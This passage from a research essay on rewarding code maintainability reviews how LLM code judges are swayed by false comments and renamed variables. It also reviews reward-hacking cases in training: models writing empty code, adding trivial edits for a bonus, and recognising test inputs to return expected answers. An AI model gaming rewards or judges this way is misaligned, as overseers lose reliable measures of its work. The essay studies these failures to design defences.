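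The language models that filter the commits read the commit message along with the code. Although they are instructed to check the message's claims, a confident message could still bias their judgments. Any such bias would affect both the training and test labels.

Expert opinion may not be a better substitute for maintenance cost. In *Evaluation of large language models for assessing code maintainability*, Dillmann, Siebert and Trendowicz (2024) used cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) from ten language models to try to predict how experts had rated 304 Java classes on statements such as "overall, this code is maintainable". Line count alone predicted the ratings better, and adding cross-entropy to it gave no significant improvement. For most of the models, code with higher cross-entropy, meaning code the model predicted less well, had better ratings, but this relationship reversed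 after adjusting for length. So a judge could agree with these experts fairly well by favouring short files, whether or not short files take less work to change.

A laboratory could check directly how often developers' preferences agree with later costs. Each cleanup commit supplies two versions of a file, and the project's history contains the rest of the code. The laboratory would first exclude commits that changed behaviour, then label both versions with the branching procedure and count how often the preferred one was cheaper to change. Four runs on each version in all 1,371 test pairs would cost about $16,600 at GPT 5.5's average cost on *SlopCodeBench*.

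### Altering code without changing what it does

The most direct evidence that appearance sways code judges comes from Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 programming-contest problems with one correct and one incorrect human solution apiece, and removed all comments. Six language models then judged whether each solution was correct, before and after each of six alterations:

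- a comment that reads "correct code"
- a comment suggesting that an expert wrote the code
- a comment suggesting that a beginner wrote it
- comments that describe the wrong task
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that nothing calls

None of these affects what the program does, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. For two of the judges, the table gives the percentage-point change in the share of Python solutions each called correct.

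| Alteration | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, incorrect code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | +7.5 | +12.1 | +18.6 | +15.4 |
| Expert author | −0.1 | +2.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Beginner author | −5.1 | −7.9 | −11.0 | −6.1 |
| Wrong task description | −24.2 | −19.4 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Random variable names | +2.6 | +7.7 | +8.8 | +11.7 |
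| Unused function | −7.0 | −4.1 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

Across all judges and languages, the wrong descriptions shifted accuracy by an average of 15.3 points, the beginner comments by 5.6, the random names by 4.3 and the unused function by 3.1. The average shift varied little by language, from 7.4 to 8.0 points. Larger models weren't reliably less affected. For example, the wrong descriptions shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and that of its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, by 16.1.

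The strangest result is that random names usually made the judges more favourable. Moon and colleagues investigated this further with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python code. Random one-letter names lowered its ratings, but random names of two or more letters raised them above those for the original, meaningful names, and the effect grew with length. Adding eight unused functions also raised the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted, from 36.5% to about 53%.

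The one remedy they tried was having the judge write test cases before its verdict. The average shift fell from 8.4 points to 4.1 on incorrect code, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct code. The judge's accuracy on unaltered code also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

### Newer judges

All six of those judges are obsolete. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) more recently tested two small open Qwen models and one of OpenAI's GPT models. They left the code unchanged but added short notes around it, then asked each judge to pick the correct one of two candidates. The 5,352 pairs cover writing code, repairing it and generating tests.

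One note called the first candidate a refined revision, edited for clarity and correctness, and the other the original draft. The results for Qwen3-4B on code repair show when this matters:

| Repairs | First candidate is | Picked first, no note | Picked first, labelled "refined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | correct | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| Easy | wrong | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Hard | correct | 43.0% | 61.6% |
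| Hard | wrong | 45.5% | 63.3% |

On easy repairs, the judge could identify which candidate worked, and the label moved its choices by two or three points. On hard repairs, it couldn't distinguish right from wrong even without the note, and the label moved its choices by about 18 points in either case. If this pattern holds for maintainability, where the evidence lies in changes nobody has made yet, labels and polish could strongly influence judgments.

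Favorable notes didn't always help a candidate. Qwen3-4B became less likely to pick a candidate described as extended and highly detailed. The GPT judge shifted most in response to a note about rich formatting and trivia, which lowered its accuracy at picking the correct test from 77.5% to 62.5%. A standard correction is difficult because the same cue can raise one judge's score and lower another's.

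These results don't establish how today's best models behave. The two Qwen judges have only three and four billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen configuration gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. Results from another task are more encouraging. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) had models predict a program's output before and after rewrites that preserve its meaning, and found them mostly robust, with some unexpected exceptions among frontier models. But a model can work out a program's output by following it step by step, and no comparable procedure exists for next year's maintenance cost.

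Nearly all of these experiments test judgments of correctness, so the case against maintainability judges is partly an inference. A judge that wrongly accepts a program with gibberish names might still give it a much lower score for readability. However, correctness has a definite answer that can help correct a judge's errors, and maintainability judges have less to correct theirs.

Agents' code may be better than human code in style but worse in structure. In *SWE-CI*, Chen and colleagues compared successful patches from models and humans on two formulas. The models' patches tended to score better on Pylint, which mostly checks for breaches of coding conventions, and worse on the maintainability index, which is based on size and complexity. Neither formula measures maintenance cost, but a judge that gave most weight to visible conventions would tend to favour the models' patches.

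### When names and comments really help

Not every response to appearance is an error. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) studies how heavily models rely on names, but notes that being able to rename a variable safely "does not mean that names are useless". Names don't affect how the program runs, but a maintainer has to read them. Moon and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt whose title gives its result: *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*.

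Names and comments also carry information that isn't elsewhere in the snapshot. If a patch calls a function defined in another file, the function's name may be the only clue to what it does. A comment can explain why the code handles a strange case, which can keep the next programmer from removing that code by mistake.

Three of Moon and colleagues' six alterations would plausibly make code harder to maintain. Random names slow readers down, a comment describing the wrong task can mislead them, and an unused function gives them more to read. A maintainability judge should lower its score for these three, but it should ignore claims that the code is correct or that an expert wrote it, unless such claims turn out to predict maintenance cost.

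Good names may be a sign of a careful programmer. If so, a critic that rewards them will predict costs well on ordinary code, even if the names themselves save no work. This is the same causal Goodhart problem as with the changelog. Measuring accuracy on existing repositories can't reveal the weakness, because good names and good designs still occur together there.

### The alter-and-rerun test

An experiment can separate justified sensitivity from the other kind by changing the appearance of code and then measuring whether later work gets cheaper. It would go as follows:

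1. Take several hundred snapshots that pass their existing tests. Make copies of each that differ in one appearance feature, such as a false boast, an accurate comment, descriptive names or meaningless names. A program can confirm that nothing else changed by comparing the parsed code, as *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* does for renaming.
2. Make another copy with a structural improvement and no extra polish. For the search tool, this could be a table of languages in place of the chain of conditions.
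3. Score every copy with the critic or judge.
4. Have the same maintainers make the same later changes to every copy, and record failures and costs. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* already does this for human and agent versions of a function.
5. For each alteration, compare the average shift in score with the average shift in measured cost.

For a critic that predicts dollars, the two shifts should be equal. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

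| Alteration | Shift in predicted cost | Shift in measured cost | Verdict on the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False boast in a comment | −$0.40 | $0.00 | Fooled by appearance |
| Descriptive names | −$0.15 | −$0.12 | Roughly right |
| Meaningless names | $0.00 | +$0.30 | Misses a real cost |
| Table of languages | −$0.05 | −$0.50 | Undervalues structure |

Themis's scores have no units, so they need a different comparison. Suppose a one-point increase in score corresponds to a saving of $0.40 when the structure improves, but only $0.02 when the names do. For each dollar saved, the score would then rise 20 times as much for better names as for better structure. Training an agent on that score would strongly favor work on names.

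One run per copy is enough if there are many snapshots, because the test needs an accurate average for each alteration rather than for each snapshot. Given GPT 5.5's costs on *SlopCodeBench*, 500 runs on each version would measure a difference in cost to within about $0.10, or 7%. Six versions, including the original, would cost about $4,500. Using the same later changes for every version should reduce the margin of error somewhat.

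That may still be too coarse. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, a full clean-up that included structural changes reduced input tokens by only 7%, and the effect of names or comments alone is probably smaller. Reducing the margin to 2% would take about 12 times as many runs and cost roughly $54,000. Human programmers should also make some of the later changes, because a comment that makes no difference to an agent could save a person an hour.

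## Training experiments that use code quality as the reward

A false boast in a patch can get it chosen over another patch once, but a model trained on the critic's score can learn to write such boasts routinely. Several teams have trained models with code quality as the reward. Most computed the reward from fixed rules, and one relied mainly on an LLM judge. None of the experiments below used a critic trained on the cost of later changes, so they apply to a maintenance-cost critic only by analogy.

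### Fixed rules and the empty file

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe REAL, a method that rewards a model when automatic checks find no faults in its code. For maintainability they used MyPy, a tool that inspects Python code without running it. It reports values of the wrong type and missing type annotations, the labels that state what kind of value a function accepts or returns. The quality reward is 1 if MyPy reports nothing and 0 otherwise, and the total is

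R = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of unit tests passed,

where α sets the balance. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

The researchers added the tests after an early attempt to reward quality alone on a set of security problems. The model learned to write empty code or only comments, which gave the critic no faults to find. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* had warned of this in 2023, noting that a model could "cheat" at avoiding compiler errors by ending the program at once. Complexity formulas can also give empty code a high score. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a case in which effectively empty output got a perfect Maintainability Index.

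Yao and colleagues then compared the rewards on 519 programming problems. The table gives results for their smallest and largest models, which have 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Reward | Passes the tests | No MyPy findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None (original model) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
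| 0.5 billion | Tests and quality | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion | None (original model) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7 billion | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7 billion | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion | Tests and quality | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The quality-only reward made the small model's correctness collapse but lowered the large model's by only 2.5 points. A likely reason is that a model that can already solve the problem can easily satisfy the checker by adding annotations to a working program. So a quality reward without tests doesn't always lead to empty files, though it seems reckless to rely on that.

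On a set of database tasks, training the large model with tests as the only reward cut the share of its programs with no detected security flaw from 88% to 6%. When the reward also included code quality, the share was 100%.

These figures all come from the same kind of check that supplied the reward. Annotations may well help the next programmer, but Python ignores them when the program runs, and they don't make a tangled function any simpler. The jump from 15.8% to 92.3% shows that the large model learned to satisfy MyPy, but it doesn't measure how long the next change would take.

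### The favourable result with GRPO

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a broader score and asked people to check the result. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a training method in which the model writes several answers to the same problem. Each answer gets an advantage

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

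and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The reward was

R = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality.

Format means that the answer contains one complete block of code, and correctness is the share of tests it passes. For quality, the researchers wrote a library that combines existing checkers with rules of their own. It looks for faults such as overly complex functions, unused code, missing documentation, careless error handling and insecure commands. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to *W*, then

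quality = 1 / (1 + W).

Three small models were trained on 200 synthetic Python problems. Each model had a control run that used the same method but no quality reward.

| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
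| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

OLMo lost more than a quarter of its correctness, so Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness holds only for Qwen and Llama. OLMo's loss is unsurprising, because the reward formula can give a weak model more for tidying its wrong answers than for correcting them. A program that fails every test but has no quality findings earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding (weight 2.5) earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64.

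To look for reward hacking, the researchers showed raters 159 unlabeled pairs of Qwen solutions, one from each run, in random order. The raters chose the solution from the quality-trained model 78.6% of the time (95% interval: 71.6% to 84.3%). This is much better evidence than the score, because the raters had no reason to agree with the checkers, but it still only reflects opinions about how code looks on first reading. The quality-trained model also got more problems right, so some raters may have preferred its solutions because they worked.

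In one published pair, both programs add up the numbers at certain positions in a list. The control version imports a library it never uses and handles an error that can't occur, because every position it looks up is inside the list. The quality-trained version omits both and adds type annotations. It also adds a special case for an empty list, which the rest of the function already handles correctly. The quality-trained version is a bit nicer, but I doubt anyone would extend it noticeably faster.

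The quality-trained model's code was also shorter on average, so padding does not explain its score. But *W* adds up all the findings in a program without dividing by its length, and a shorter program has less code for the checkers to flag. Training may have shortened the code partly for this reason.

The measurements cover the score, the tests, the length and readers' preferences for the program as first written, and do not involve any later changes to it. The study shows that a small model can learn to write code that people like better, but whether that code costs less to maintain remains an open question.

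### Quality training under independent measurement

Kadam ran a similar experiment and evaluated the results with measures that were not part of the reward. The experiment used two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with about 31 and 26 billion parameters, and the reward combined passing the tests with having no findings from code-checking tools. At test time, the trained model wrote four candidates per task, and a ranker chose one using the public tests and the tools' findings. The untrained model also wrote four candidates per task and used the same ranker, so any difference comes from the training.

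| Measure | 31B, untrained | 31B, trained | 26B, untrained | 26B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.23 | 12.93 | 20.65 | 13.96 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 8.86 | 8.39 | 9.91 | 9.37 |
| LLM judge's rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |

The issue count, which relies partly on the same tools as the reward, fell by about a third. The changes in complexity were within the margin of error. The judge's rating rose clearly only for the 26B model, by 0.17 points. Human raters, who did not know which technique had produced the code, rated the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on the same scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The models had learned to avoid what the tools flag, but the other measures showed little further improvement.

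This result can be consistent with the 78.6% preference because the two experiments had different baselines. Letting the untrained 31B model make four attempts and ranking them had already raised its rating from 3.74 to 4.48. Robeyns and Aitchison compared their model with one that had no such help. A forced choice between two programs can also reveal a small, consistent difference that a five-point scale misses. Training on a quality score may well produce code that readers prefer but give a team little it couldn't get by sampling a few more patches.

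Kadam's human raters were Kadam and an engineer at the same company, and their agreement was moderate. Complexity formulas and ratings are also only proxies for maintenance cost. Still, testing the reward with separate measures is the right approach, because a reward always looks effective when the tool that computes it also scores the results.

### A bonus for more edits

Microsoft's report *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the model behind Copilot's inline suggestions, which predicts the next edits a programmer will want. Its reward is based mainly on an LLM judge. Automatic checks first reject malformed edits, then the judge rates the rest from 0 to 1. An edit passes if it scores at least 0.8.

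The team wanted the model to suggest several related edits at once, so that the editor could show the later ones without another call to the model. In some training runs, they added a bonus of 0.1 for two edits and 0.2 for three or more, and subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. To protect quality, they gave the bonus only if the judge's score was at least 0.7.

Even with the threshold, the model could earn more for a worse response, because the threshold checked the quality of the whole response and not whether each extra edit was worth making. Suppose the judge gives a single good edit 0.9, which the penalty reduces to 0.8. If the model adds a pointless comment elsewhere and the judge's score drops to 0.8, the bonus brings the total to 0.9.

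The models learned to add meaningless edits such as trivial comments. Across nine candidate models trained with variants of the bonus and nine trained without it, the median number of edits per response was 1.41 with the bonus and 1.33 without. The median acceptance rate on the team's main offline benchmark was 30.7% with the bonus and 34.4% without, though the rejection rate was also slightly lower with the bonus, at 21.6% against 23.0%. The two groups differed in other ways too, and the team makes no statistical claims, so the evidence for reward hacking comes as much from reading the models' output as from these numbers.

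A maintenance reward could fail in the same way. A bonus for small functions or thorough documentation, given whenever the tests pass, would encourage a model to split functions unnecessarily and document the obvious while still passing the tests.

The team dropped the bonus and left such trade-offs to the judge. This avoids a crude rule but relies more on a scorer that can be influenced by how code looks. The judge already had 14 criteria to apply, and it did not reliably catch one recurring mistake in how the model inserted new lines. The team added a second judge that checked only for that mistake and could set the reward to zero.

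In an online trial of the resulting model, the number of characters that users accepted and still had in their code five minutes later changed by +1.3%, with a margin of error of 9.6%. The trial compared a new system with an older one, so it can't isolate the judge's effect, and five minutes is far too short to reveal a maintenance problem.

### The missing experiment with a learned critic

Learned critics are the least explored of the three kinds of reward. In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2023) trained a reward model on quality metrics from static analysis, then trained a language model to maximize the reward model's score. The generated tests improved substantially. But the reward model could only learn to reproduce the fixed rules that generated its labels, and the task was writing tests rather than code that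 someone would later extend.

Kadam lists learned verifiers and reward models for any aspect of code quality among the least studied areas, and describes verifiers that capture maintainability as "largely missing". The review found one recent exception for security, a model trained on an analysis tool's labels, but it was reportedly used to choose among finished programs rather than to train the model that writes them. Of the 124 studies that changed a model through training, only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

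The most important experiment for a maintenance-cost critic would train a coding model using a learned maintainability score as the reward, then evaluate the resulting code with independent measures. Kadam's review describes no such study, but it could have missed one because Kadam was unable to obtain 687 of the 1,777 papers sought. The Copilot report, which came out after the review's search ended in October 2026, doesn't qualify because its reward was a prompted judge of edits. Themis, the reward model trained on cleanup commits, could already supply the score for such an experiment.

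### Penalizing broken behaviour

A reward can also depend on what a patch does to the rest of the program. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVE*, combined related pull requests from real projects into larger tasks and trained agents on them with the reward

R = 0.15 × share of new tests passed + 0.5 × graph credit + 0.25 × solved − 0.1 × regressions.

"Solved" is 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. Regressions are tests that passed before the patch and fail after it. Graph credit accounts for dependencies between parts of the task. Each part's credit is the share of its own tests that pass or the lowest credit of any part it depends on, whichever is smaller. Graph credit is the average over all parts.

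In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to add a column to a database, make it available to the program, and then use it in two other places. The agent wrote only the code for those two uses. The tests for that code passed because they used a stand-in for the database, so the agent passed 7 of 12 tests (58%). Its graph credit was zero because everything it had written depended on a column that didn't exist.

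To see what each term contributed, Li and colleagues removed the terms one at a time and retrained a four-billion-parameter model. Without the regression penalty, the regression rate rose from 1.8% to 4.7%. The share of tasks solved fell only from 12.7% to 12.4%, so measuring the solve rate alone would have missed most of the penalty's effect.

However, the missing regression penalty can't fully explain the 4.7% regression rate. A simpler reward, based only on the share of new tests passed, also has no such penalty, yet Li and colleagues report that its regression rate stayed below 2.3%. Graph credit may push the model towards riskier edits that a penalty would restrain, or the one graph-credit run without the penalty may have been unlucky. Repeating the runs would show which explanation is right.

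The penalty is closer to maintenance cost than an annotation count or a patch count is. In SWE-Maintain, the benchmark of three-change episodes, most of the disadvantage of building on an agent's own code came from starting points that already failed an earlier test. An agent that breaks less leaves fewer such starting points. The penalty is also harder to fake, because a pointless comment raises the number of edits without making a broken feature work. However, the tests run on the same patch that earns the reward, before anyone requests another change, so the penalty doesn't apply to a patch that works but is badly designed. A model could also avoid every regression by changing nothing, so the reward needs its other terms.

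### Defences and how far anyone has tested them

The tricks in these experiments call for different defences. Some remove code, as with the empty files, and others add to it, as with Copilot's trivial comments. Agents can also rearrange code to suit a formula, which accounted for most of the improvement in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. They can also exploit the tests, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

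These examples don't show how often such tricks occur. Neither the REAL paper nor the Copilot report gives a rate for the trick it describes. Kadam cites a benchmark in which GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks by attacking the tests, but its designers built it to expose that behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work could be far lower.

| Defence | Tested in training on code? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
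| Combine quality with tests | Yes, in REAL | Cosmetic changes to working code |
| Pay for quality only if every test passes | Not compared directly with a weighted sum | Cosmetic changes, and attacks on the tests |
| Penalize regressions | Yes, in one WEAVE ablation | Bad design that breaks nothing yet |
| Control for length | Kadam found no code study that did so | Other appearance features |
| Run fresh sequential evaluations on the trained model | Not in these experiments | Changes nobody thought to include |
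| Retrain the critic on the trained model's code | Not for maintenance cost | Whatever the new labels miss |

Rewarding quality only when every test passes would fix the problem with OLMo, because a clean program that fails its tests would get no reward. But weak models would rarely get any reward. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, since every advantage is zero. If a model has a 5% chance of passing and writes eight answers per problem, all eight fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At a 20% chance, they all fail 17% of the time. Multiplying quality by the share of tests passed would be a reasonable compromise, because partly working programs would still get some reward and programs that pass no tests would get none.

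Length is hard to handle because it can bias a critic's scores but also predicts cost. Kadam warns that judges' scores may rise with length, as they do for chatbot answers, while rewards from code checkers push the other way, towards short or empty programs. A developer could remove the influence of length by subtracting the expected score for a program of that length. But line count was the best predictor of the next change's cost in *SlopCodeBench*, so this would discard some of the critic's most useful information. Correcting for length also failed to fix overoptimization in the earlier chatbot experiments. It seems better to leave length in the critic's prediction and add padded and squeezed copies of the code to the alter-and-rerun test.

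A new sequential evaluation would test whether the quality reward makes code easier to change later. A laboratory would train two copies of a model, one with the quality reward and one without, and have both write first versions of programs for new requests. The same outside agent would then make the later changes to both sets of programs, since the training may have changed the model's skill as well as its style. With 500 first versions from each model and one later change to each, the 1,000 runs would cost about $1,500 at GPT 5.5's average price on *SlopCodeBench*, which is little compared with the cost of most training runs. The GRPO study could have included a small version of this test, and its two Qwen models would be a good place to start.

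Retraining the critic on the new model's code guards against extremal Goodhart, but it costs more because it needs new labels. Labelling 1,000 new snapshots with 12 later runs each would cost about $18,000 per round at the same price. Developers could reduce this cost by labelling only a sample of the snapshots. The sample should include those whose scores have risen most since the last round, which are the most likely to contain a trick, and some random ones to avoid skewing the estimate of average maintenance cost. If the critic's score keeps rising while the measured maintenance cost stays flat, developers should stop training and look at what the model has started to write.
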